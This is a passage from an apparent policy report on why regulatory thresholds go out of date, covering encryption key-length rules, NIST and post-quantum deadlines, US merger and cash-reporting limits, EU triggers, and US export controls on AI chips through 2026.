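Three key-length thresholds from the 1990s remain in the American and Wassenaar export lists in 2026. The lists cover products that encrypt information with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits, an RSA or ordinary Diffie-Hellman key longer than 512 bits, or an elliptic-curve key longer than 112 bits. Elliptic-curve ciphers are a newer kind of public-key encryption that can use shorter keys.

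These key-length thresholds no longer keep exported products weak, because companies can export most stronger products under broad exemptions, some of which require a review or a report. The thresholds now determine which products fall under the encryption rules. The main symmetric cipher in use, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has keys of at least 128 bits, so the 56-bit threshold covers almost every modern product that encrypts data. The rules therefore separate sensitive exports from ordinary ones almost entirely through the exemptions for mass-market products, published source code and other categories.

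## Numbers that carry a formula or an expiry date, 2000 to 2026

The 56-bit threshold has stayed on the export lists since the 1990s because nothing in the rules makes officials reconsider it. Under other rules, thresholds expire on a set date, follow a published statistic, or must be reviewed when a particular event occurs.

### A key length for every year

In 2001 two cryptographers, Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul, published a formula that gives a minimum key length for any year. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, start from DES, the 56-bit cipher that the US government introduced in 1977. The user names the last year in which they would have trusted DES, and the formula adds bits for the years since then. For symmetric keys it is

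bits = 56 + (y − s) × (12/m + t/b) − log2(v)

The key must be adequate until year y, and s is the last year in which the user trusted DES. Computing power doubles every m months, and an attacker's budget doubles every b years. Users set t to 1 if they measure computing power per dollar, and to 0 to ignore budgets. The last term is a small correction for a cipher that runs v times slower than DES, because searching its keys is slower too.

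Lenstra and Verheul suggest 1982 for s, because the government was supposed to review DES every five years. They set m to 18 and b to 10, taking the budget figure from the growth of the US gross national product (GNP). With t and v both equal to 1, the minimum grows by 12/18 + 1/10, or about 0.77 bits a year. For 2026 the formula gives

56 + 44 × 0.767 = 89.7

or 90 bits after rounding up.

The formula increases the number over time, but people still have to choose where it starts. A user who would have trusted DES until 1995 needs only 80 bits in 2026, and finding such a key takes about a thousandth of the work of finding a 90-bit key. Blaze and colleagues, who wanted protection from the best-funded attackers, had recommended 75 bits for 1996. Lenstra and Verheul's default for that year is 67 bits because they started from what businesses had accepted.

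The formula needs another assumption for RSA keys, because mathematicians keep finding better ways to factor large numbers. It assumes that these improvements halve the work of factoring every 18 months, in addition to the gains from faster computers. The resulting minimum key length for 2026 is 2,236 bits.

Factoring records offer a rough test of the formula. Under it, a 512-bit RSA key was adequate until about 1986, and researchers first factored one in 1999, some 14 years later. A 768-bit key was adequate until late 1994, and researchers factored one 15 years later, in December 2009, so up to then the formula had kept pace with the attacks. But the next record, an 829-bit number, came only in 2020, almost 24 years after the formula's date for a key of that size. Progress in public factoring had slowed relative to the formula. Lenstra and Verheul would call this a safe error, because they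 wanted a cautious minimum and assumed that secret research was years ahead of published work.

The formula allows for gradual progress but not a sudden discovery. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make a popular encryption method useless, as had happened to one family of ciphers in the 1980s. They also left out quantum computers, which would break every public-key method they covered if anyone built a large enough one. Lenstra published a version with fewer settings in 2004, and *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry and Bulens, 2020) offers an online calculator for it.

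### The retirement dates of NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for US federal agencies, publishes tables of dates instead of a formula. It rates each encryption method by its security strength, which measures in bits how hard it is to find the key. A 1,024-bit RSA key has a strength of about 80 bits, and a 2,048-bit key has 112. In 2005 NIST announced in its guide SP 800-57 that agencies would have to move from 80 bits to 112 by the end of 2010, and would then move to 128 at the end of 2030.

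A companion document, SP 800-131A, sets out the dates for individual methods, and NIST has revised it several times.

| Method | Planned last year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SKIPJACK, an 80-bit cipher | 2010 | Retired on time |
| Signatures with 80-bit strength, such as 1,024-bit RSA | 2010 | Extended to 2013 |
| Two-key Triple DES, a cipher that applies DES three times | 2010 | Extended to 2015, with a limit on the data encrypted under each key |
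| Three-key Triple DES, with 112-bit strength | 2030 | Retired early, after 2023 |
| Public-key methods with 112-bit strength, such as 2,048-bit RSA | 2030 | A 2024 draft would allow them for longer, at the user's risk |

NIST explained the extension to 2013 shortly after the original deadline had passed. Barker and Roginsky (2011) write in *Transitions* that factoring had advanced more slowly than researchers had expected in 2005. The team that factored a 768-bit number thought a 1,024-bit number would be a thousand times harder to factor, which suggested that doing so would take another six or seven years. Some widely used protocols also still required 1,024-bit keys.

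Slow progress in factoring is a good reason to postpone a deadline, because it means the old keys are safer than expected. Software that still needs the old keys is a weaker reason, since some software will be late for any deadline. NIST gave both reasons in 2011 for extending its deadline to 2013, but did not extend it again.

These expiry dates worked much better than the sunset clause in the Motor Car Act of 1903 because a replacement was ready. When NIST retired 80-bit keys, agencies could already buy products with longer ones. NIST also retires methods in stages. Agencies may still use a "deprecated" method if they accept the risk, and "legacy use" lets them read old data but not protect new data, so an agency that misses a deadline doesn't lose access to its own files.

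Three-key Triple DES encrypts data in blocks of only 64 bits, and in 2016 researchers showed that an attacker who records enough traffic can use repeated blocks to recover parts of a message. Key length no longer measured the cipher's main weakness, so NIST replaced the retirement date in its table with an earlier one.

In *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, Barker and Roginsky (2024) propose softening the 2030 deadline for public-key methods for a different reason. Agencies will soon have to replace these methods with ones that resist quantum computers, and moving to longer RSA keys first would mean doing the work twice. The draft keeps the 2030 deadline for symmetric ciphers and for hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data.

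### The move to post-quantum encryption

Post-quantum encryption relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer to solve. NIST published its first standards for it in 2024. The government had already set 2035 as the target for federal systems to adopt such methods, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

In November 2024 NIST published a draft timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). The draft would deprecate RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to a talk by Regenscheid (2026). It would retire whole families of methods, whatever the key length, because a large quantum computer could break long RSA keys almost as easily as short ones.

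In June 2026, President Trump brought the deadline forward for the most important civilian systems. His order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), gives agencies until the end of 2030 to adopt post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys and until the end of 2031 for digital signatures. The deadline for key agreement comes first because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, but can't use one to forge signatures until then.

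The order cites this threat but no particular discovery. NIST followed in October with guidance for agencies, warning that the dates "leave little margin" (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, had already chosen 2029 for their own systems.

On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of NIST's main post-quantum standards. An internal version of its Claude model found the results. One paper describes a faster way for a quantum computer to attack the standards, while the other three support their security. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would still need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

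Two days later, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had told the government about potentially more serious discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods at once. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that these weaknesses were separate from the four papers. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) notes that there was still no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

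The discoveries did not change the dates in the June order, which excludes national security systems, but they coincided with changes to private deadlines. According to a security newsletter, BagheeraAltered's *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (2026), Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their systems in the first half of 2027.

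On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will also stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, which are elliptic-curve keys used to certify the identity of websites. NIST rates these keys at 128 bits of security, which meets its minimum for the years after 2030, and its draft timetable would allow them until 2035. A company that controls a browser can retire a key much faster than a government can. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which methods their discoveries weaken, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NIST dates are now too late.

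### Merger notices and cash reports

Two American thresholds, both dating from the 1970s and both in dollars, make a useful comparison because lawmakers indexed only one of them.

Companies planning a large merger must notify the US government and wait before completing it. A 1976 law set the main threshold at $15 million, and it stayed there for 24 years while the economy grew more than fivefold in dollar terms. Congress raised it to $50 million in 2000 and required it to be adjusted each year in line with GNP, starting in 2005. Notices fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002, although a slump in mergers explains part of the drop.

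The Federal Trade Commission now calculates the new threshold each January. It reached $126.4 million in 2025 and $133.9 million in February 2026. The adjustment can also lower the threshold, which fell from $94 million to $92 million after the economy shrank in 2020. Few companies would have asked for that cut, and Congress would probably not have taken the time to vote on it.

If Congress had indexed the threshold to consumer prices instead of GNP, it would be about $88 million rather than $133.9 million, because the economy has grown faster than prices. Indexing to GNP keeps the threshold at a constant share of the economy, so a merger has to be larger in real terms each decade before the companies must report it. Indexing also doesn't make price a better measure of harm to competition, since buying a small but promising rival can do harm at a price far below the threshold.

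American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which uses the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion. The Treasury set this threshold by regulation in 1972, and it was still $10,000 at the end of 2025. If it had risen with consumer prices, it would have been about $77,000 by then. The rule originally covered exceptional sums, but because of inflation it now also covers ordinary ones, such as the price of a used car, and banks file more than 20 million reports a year.

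This is number drift caused by inflation. The Treasury could always have corrected it without Congress, but had little reason to, because investigators receive more reports as the threshold's real value falls, while banks and their customers bear the cost. American intelligence agencies had a similar incentive to leave the 40-bit encryption limit unchanged.

In March 2025 the Treasury lowered the threshold to $200 for cheque cashers and similar businesses in some areas near the Mexican border, where it was looking for drug money. It raised that figure to $1,000 in September. In October, by contrast, senators introduced a bill to raise the national threshold to $30,000, still less than half its original real value, and adjust it for inflation every five years.

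### Shares and triggers in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The figure is a tenth of the EU's population, which was about 447 million in 2020. If the population changes by at least 5%, the European Commission must reset the number to a tenth through a delegated act, which amends details of a law.

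The Commission has had no reason to use this power. The population was about 450 million in 2025 and would have to reach roughly 470 million to require a change. The threshold has aged well so far, mainly because lawmakers tied it to population, which changes slowly.

Counting users has proved harder than counting the population. Zalando, a German online clothes shop, reported more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only those who viewed goods from outside sellers should count, which would have put it below the threshold. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which customers had seen which goods. The formula for adjusting the threshold did not help settle the dispute, which was about how many users Zalando had.

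Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of gas. Under EU rules, companies outside finance must put certain derivatives through a clearing house, which guarantees payment, if their positions exceed a threshold. Contracts that only protect a company from price changes in its own business do not count. The EU set the threshold for commodity derivatives at €3 billion in 2012. When energy prices soared in 2021 and 2022, companies came close to the threshold without trading more gas. The Commission raised it to €4 billion in November 2022, more than a year after prices began to climb.

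A 2024 reform therefore required the EU's markets regulator to design a mechanism that would start a review after large price movements. The Commission adopted the triggers in a delegated regulation in July 2026. They determine when officials must review the thresholds, but officials still decide whether to change them. Reviews should no longer have to wait for companies to complain, as reviews of computer export controls did. It is too early to know whether the triggers will produce faster changes.

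### Satellite images of Israel

A 1996 US law limits how much detail American companies may show in satellite images of Israel. The government may license such images only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources. In theory, this threshold can never go out of date, because it changes with what the market offers.

In practice, someone has to establish what the market offers. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which licenses private imaging satellites, set the limit at 2 metres, so each pixel covers a square of ground 2 metres wide. Airbus, a European company not subject to the law, began selling images with half-metre pixels in 2012, after launching its first Pléiades satellite. In 2018, Oxford researchers who used satellite images to study archaeological sites documented that such images were available and argued that the limit no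 longer had a legal basis.

NOAA changed the limit from 2 metres to 0.4 metres in the summer of 2020, about eight years after Airbus began selling half-metre images. A half-metre image has 16 pixels for every one in a 2-metre image, enough to show individual cars and small buildings that are blurred at 2 metres. Other foreign companies had sold images with pixels of about 1 metre several years before Airbus, so eight years is a cautious estimate of the delay.

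The law set no deadline for checking the market and no test for when an image was "available". American companies lost sales, but mapping one small country was a minor part of their business, and loosening the limit was diplomatically awkward. Officials made the opposite mistake with computer exports, raising that threshold in 2002 without a foreign availability assessment. Both rules depended on a finding that nobody was required to make by a set date.

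### When a formula works

The merger threshold has changed every year since 2005 because the law specifies which statistic officials must use, when to use it and how to calculate the new threshold. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the statistic, gross national product (GNP), for many other purposes. No single company can change GNP enough to avoid filing a merger notice, and a company that disagrees with the result can lobby only Congress.

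The satellite law had a comparably clear principle but no published data series to go with it. An official had to collect the evidence, decide whether it was good enough and sign a finding that someone would dislike. NOAA could fail to act at any of these steps. A good index is not enough either. The government publishes consumer prices every month, but no rule ties the $10,000 cash threshold to them.

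A formula also needs a measure that stays valid. Lenstra and Verheul's formula works only as long as longer keys make encryption safer, and it would be useless if somebody found a shortcut that defeats every practical key length. Adjusting such a number on schedule can even do harm, because regular updates make it look as though someone has checked that the rule still works. NIST avoided this by treating its dates as defaults. A method retires on the planned date unless NIST acts earlier, as it did with Triple DES.

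That flexibility depends on technical staff whom users trust and who do not profit from delay. The Treasury had the same legal freedom to change its cash threshold but did not use it for more than half a century. A mandatory formula is safer than discretion when the agency in charge benefits from an outdated number.

### Why AI lacks an agreed index

An AI training threshold could in principle follow a formula too, such as one set relative to the largest existing models. The first obstacle is that nobody has settled which way the threshold should move. It should rise with the size of training runs if it is meant to cover only the few largest developers, and fall with algorithmic progress if it is meant to mark a fixed level of capability. Regulators can't use an AI statistic to choose between these purposes, just as Congress could not use GNP to decide whether to protect competition in small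 markets or spare companies paperwork.

If lawmakers want a compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability, they need an accurate rate of algorithmic progress, because small differences in the rate compound quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 12 months, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall to about 1.3 × 10^24 after three years. If it halves every six months, the threshold should fall to about 1.6 × 10^23, eight times lower. Competent statisticians could defend either rate by using different tests of capability, and the choice of rate would decide which companies the law covers.

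The data are also harder to get than data on prices or population. A statistical agency can survey thousands of businesses, so an error by one barely affects the total. Only a few developers train the largest AI models, and they often keep the amount of compute secret. If a law tied the threshold to their figures, each developer would know that its own report could change its duties. Capability tests have a different weakness, because models eventually score close to the maximum and researchers have to replace the test. A formula based on the old test would then stop working, much as the US law that named MTOPS required officials to keep using a failing measure.

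Fast growth also makes a threshold harder to keep up to date. The merger threshold falls behind the economy by about 5% between yearly updates. A quantity that grows fourfold a year grows by about 12% in a month, so an AI threshold would need roughly two updates a month to stay as accurate. A developer starting a training run of several months would not know which threshold would apply at the end. Lawmakers could apply the threshold in force on the day training starts, but they would then need a reliable way to establish that date, which can be hard because developers often build a new model on parts of an old one.

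## Export thresholds for AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, updates US limits on AI chips by rewriting them, not by applying a formula. It can do this quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it put a rule into force without first asking for public comments. BIS also set the chip limits without waiting for the other Wassenaar members to agree. The need for their consent had delayed the replacement of MTOPS.

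The aim of the controls had changed too. In the 1990s, officials raised the threshold as computers improved. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, rejected this "sliding scale", which aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and called for "as large a lead as possible". A fixed limit suits that aim because the gap between the chips China may buy and the best ones on the market widens each year. Some of this widening is therefore intended, although a fixed limit also catches products that officials probably never meant to control.

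### October 2022: speed and transfer rate

In August 2022, US officials told the chip designer Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 AI chips to China. That October, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) replaced the named products with general limits. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processed, came to 4,800 or more.
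- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, explains that this figure covers all of a chip's connections except those to memory.

The A100 only just met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, which is 4% above the limit. Its transfer rate was exactly 600 GB/s. Officials had apparently built the rule around a well-known product, as they had with the Cray-1 in 1988.

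The transfer rate matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Nvidia could easily reduce this rate. In November 2022, one month after the rule, it announced the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut to 400 GB/s. The H800, a version of the faster H100 with the same cut, followed in March 2023. Both chips kept the processing speed of the originals, so Chinese companies could still buy the computing power that the rule was meant to deny them.

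### October 2023: TPP and performance density

BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule. One complaint was that the rule did not define an "operation", so companies could not be sure how to calculate a chip's score. BIS (2023) agreed, and worked with a committee of industry advisers on a new measure, total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The advertised speed already includes this doubling, so TPP is that speed multiplied by the bit length.

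If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest score among them. An A100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each 8-bit operation counts half as much, so its score is 4,992 either way. Weighting operations by bit length avoids the inflated scores that shorter numbers produced under the old CTP formula.

The rule also introduced a second measure:

performance density = TPP / die area

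Die area is the surface of the processor's silicon in square millimetres, counting only parts made with modern three-dimensional transistors. The A100 has 826 square millimetres, while the H100 and H20 have 814:

- **A100:** 312 × 16 = 4,992 TPP, and 4,992 / 826 = 6.0
- **H100:** 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP, and 15,832 / 814 = 19.4
- **H20:** 148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP, and 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

Under the new limits, as listed by the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, a chip fell into the stricter tier if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, companies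 could export some chips just below the main limit after notifying the government.

The density test makes it harder to avoid the licence requirement by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, below the 4,800 threshold, but would still need a licence because it would keep the A100's density of 6.0. Four equal chips would avoid the requirement, because each would have a TPP of 1,248, too low for the density test to apply. Buyers would then have to connect four times as many chips to get the same total performance.

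The new limits contained no transfer rate, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it from the controls, and the A800 and H800 both exceeded 4,800 TPP. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP 1.3% below 2,400 and a density below 3.2, which puts it outside both tiers. It has the same large die as an H100 but only about 15% of the TPP. The unused silicon counts towards the die area, which lowers the density score.

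| Chip for China | Limit it stayed under | Its own figure | Time from rule to product | Time until US officials blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s transfer rate | 400 | 1 month | 11 months |
| H800 | 600 GB/s transfer rate | 400 | 5 months | Nearly 7 months |
| H20 | 2,400 TPP and a density of 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | Under 1 month to first reports, 3 to 4 months to orders | About 14 months from first orders |

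BIS took 12 months to replace its first limits, but Nvidia took only one to five months to design around each version. Nvidia could do this by disabling parts of a chip it already made, whereas BIS had to collect evidence, consult other departments and write a rule that applied to every company.

### Gaming cards and general-purpose processors

The 2023 rule also covered the RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card that Nvidia had launched for computer games a year earlier. The card performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 5,285. The 2022 rule had not covered it because the card lacked fast connections to other chips. BIS closed the A800 loophole by dropping the transfer-rate test, but that test had also separated gaming cards from data-centre chips.

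BIS tried to protect consumer products by exempting chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP was below 4,800. In December 2023, two months after the rule, Nvidia announced the RTX 4090D for China, with about 11% fewer processing cores than the standard RTX 4090 and a TPP of around 4,700. The next model, the RTX 5090 of January 2025, had a TPP of about 6,700, or 40% above the limit, and its Chinese version had a TPP of 4,750.

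There is a good but incomplete case for calling this over-inclusion. The RTX 4090 is a poor choice for training a large model because it has only 24 gigabytes of memory and slow connections to other cards. However, the trade press reported in late 2023 that Chinese workshops were refitting these cards for use in AI servers.

Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, are a clearer case. BIS did not list them among the chips the rule was meant to cover, although it named them in a separate, broader control that it updated at the same time. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University checked more than 900 AI chip products against the rules. Three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full licence for China, and thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to fall into the lower tier.

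Designers had been adding circuits for AI arithmetic to CPUs, partly because moving data to a separate AI chip takes time. CSET expected this trend to push more CPUs over the limits. It thought American companies would probably disable these circuits in CPUs sold in China, while Chinese customers might switch to domestic processors before any ban affected them. But exempting CPUs would let China use them to run finished AI models, freeing its scarcer AI chips for training.

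Manufacturers rarely publish the speed figure that TPP requires for a CPU. Take a hypothetical server processor with 64 cores, 1,500 square millimetres of silicon and 2,048 8-bit operations per core in each clock cycle. At its basic clock speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP is

2,048 × 64 × 1.9 billion / 1 trillion × 8 = 1,992

with a density of 1.3, which is outside both tiers. At 2.9 billion cycles, the speed all its cores can reach when cooling allows, its TPP is 3,041 and its density 2.0, which puts it in the lower tier. CSET used the faster speed where it was available, but noted that BIS had not told companies which one to use.

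### Memory bandwidth and the H20

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, which is a reasonable guide to its value for training. But inference (running a trained model) often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from its memory. The H20 calculates slowly but has very fast memory.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate, in GB/s | Memory bandwidth, in GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
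| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

A language model produces its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read that much, and an H20 needs 17.5. The arithmetic requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which take less than half a millisecond even on the H20. Both chips spend most of their time reading from memory, so the H20 produces each token faster.

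The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the H20's advantage over the banned H100 at 20% for inference, which matches this calculation. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. Arithmetic then takes up more of the time, and the H100 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20.

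When BIS chose its limits, inference played a small part in developing advanced models. By early 2025, developers were using it to generate training data, to run reinforcement learning and to let models reason for longer before answering. This made the H20 more valuable to AI developers, although its TPP had not changed. Lowering the TPP limit would have been a clumsy remedy for this metric drift, because TPP does not measure the H20's strength in inference, and a limit low enough to cover the chip would also have covered many more gaming cards and CPUs.

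BIS first controlled memory only when it was sold separately. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Federal Register, 5 December 2024) covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply data to an AI processor, if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A company could still export the same memory attached to a processor that passed the TPP and density tests, such as the H20.

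By spring 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. IFP argued that BIS could stop the sale under a different part of the 2022 rule, which restricted chips destined for a supercomputer in China. The accounting firm KPMG describes the rule as defining a supercomputer as a system of 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach this limit. To stay under it, the buyers would have had to spread their chips across around 500 separate data centres, which was hard to believe.

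In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that buyers would use it in supercomputers. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or transfer rate. Officials were now restricting chips by the relevant measure, 18 months after the rule that the H20 was designed to pass, but they did so in a letter to a company. In July they told Nvidia that they would grant the licences.

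### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the total computing power that most countries could import. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* divided countries into tiers, as the computer rules of 1996 had done. Close allies faced few limits, and countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most other countries could each import chips totalling up to 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, with larger amounts for approved data-centre companies. The rule also restricted exports of some AI models' weights.

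BIS counted TPP rather than chips because chips differ so much in computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes an exemption for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, which the White House equated with about 1,700 advanced chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, almost exactly the score of an H100. JD Supra cites a threshold of 253 million TPP, above which some exporters had to send BIS a certificate before shipping. At the same rate, that is about 16,000 chips.

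A limit on total TPP is harder to design around than a limit on each chip, because it does not depend on how a manufacturer divides computing power among chips. It can still go out of date. Nvidia's B200, which was already reaching customers, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 26.9 million TPP would cover only about 750 of them.

The diffusion rule was never tested in practice. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Removing most of the rule from the regulations took another 18 months, and in the meantime companies were unsure which parts still applied.

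Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, even if those companies operated elsewhere. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. Exporters waited more than a year to learn whether it still applied, until BIS confirmed that it did in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*). BIS (2026) reasoned that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it.

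### January 2026: a route for the H200

In January 2026, BIS made it possible for Nvidia to sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporting these chips to China still requires a licence, but officials now consider each application individually instead of normally refusing it.

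The new numbers again fit existing products closely. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the AI hardware installer Introl, lists AMD's MI325X with a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s and a TPP of 20,800, which is 1% below the limit. BIS named both the MI325X and Nvidia's H200 in the rule. It limited the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States, so companies could not use it for a new chip designed to fit the limits.

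Exporters also have to meet conditions that do not depend on a chip's speed:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
- Sales to China must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

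A published rule on finished AI chips now included memory bandwidth, as IFP had proposed, but the rule loosened the controls. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20 and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. For a developer training models, the H200 is a far bigger improvement over the H20 than the difference in memory bandwidth suggests.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change by arguing, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology." A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, blamed Nvidia's lobbying for the change. The rule's effect depends heavily on how carefully officials review each application. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler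 had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

### November 2026: computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country. BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

Under the new threshold, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading its chips among several linked buildings, as buyers of clustered computers could in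 the 1990s.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 2,400 A100s, 760 H200s or 330 B200s, which is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits. A customer just below the threshold could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about five months at full speed. At the roughly 40% of full speed that chips sustain in practice, the run would take a year or more. The limit would therefore slow the training of such a model but not prevent it.

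BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered the risk of smuggling through these countries higher than normal. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the secretary has wide discretion to decide which buyers need more safeguards. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

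### The dispute over the controls

People who call the controls porous and outdated disagree about how to fix them. IFP wants to tighten them. It reported in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, had used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. News of the planned memory controls leaked almost six months early, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply of memory. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold legally.

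Nvidia wanted looser controls. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Chinese chipmakers had gained customers and a reason to improve, which BIS had acknowledged in 2023 might happen. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the argument, but a control that builds up a foreign competitor does eventually become useless, because buyers can get comparable chips from that competitor.

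Defenders of the controls point to how quickly BIS closed the A800 and H800 loophole. In 2023 BIS also promised to keep reviewing limits that might need to change. It defended putting rules into force without long notice, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Huawei's memory purchases suggest that BIS was right about stockpiling.

IFP also gives evidence that the controls had an effect. It cites DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Huawei's best chip in early 2025, the 910C, reportedly had about 60% of an H100's inference performance, and Huawei might have had enough parts for only about a million of them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which they would have had little reason to do if Chinese chips had been good and plentiful.

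The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Chinese companies can build strong models with the chips they have and still be held back by a shortage of better ones. Revising the limits quickly helped most when the loophole was easy to see, as with the A800, whose specification showed which number Nvidia had changed. It helped less with the H20, because officials first had to recognise that inference had become more important. IFP thought this had been clear to AI engineers for almost a year when it wrote, and by then Chinese companies already had about a million H20s, which a new limit would not affect.

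## Training-compute thresholds enter the law, 2023 to 2025

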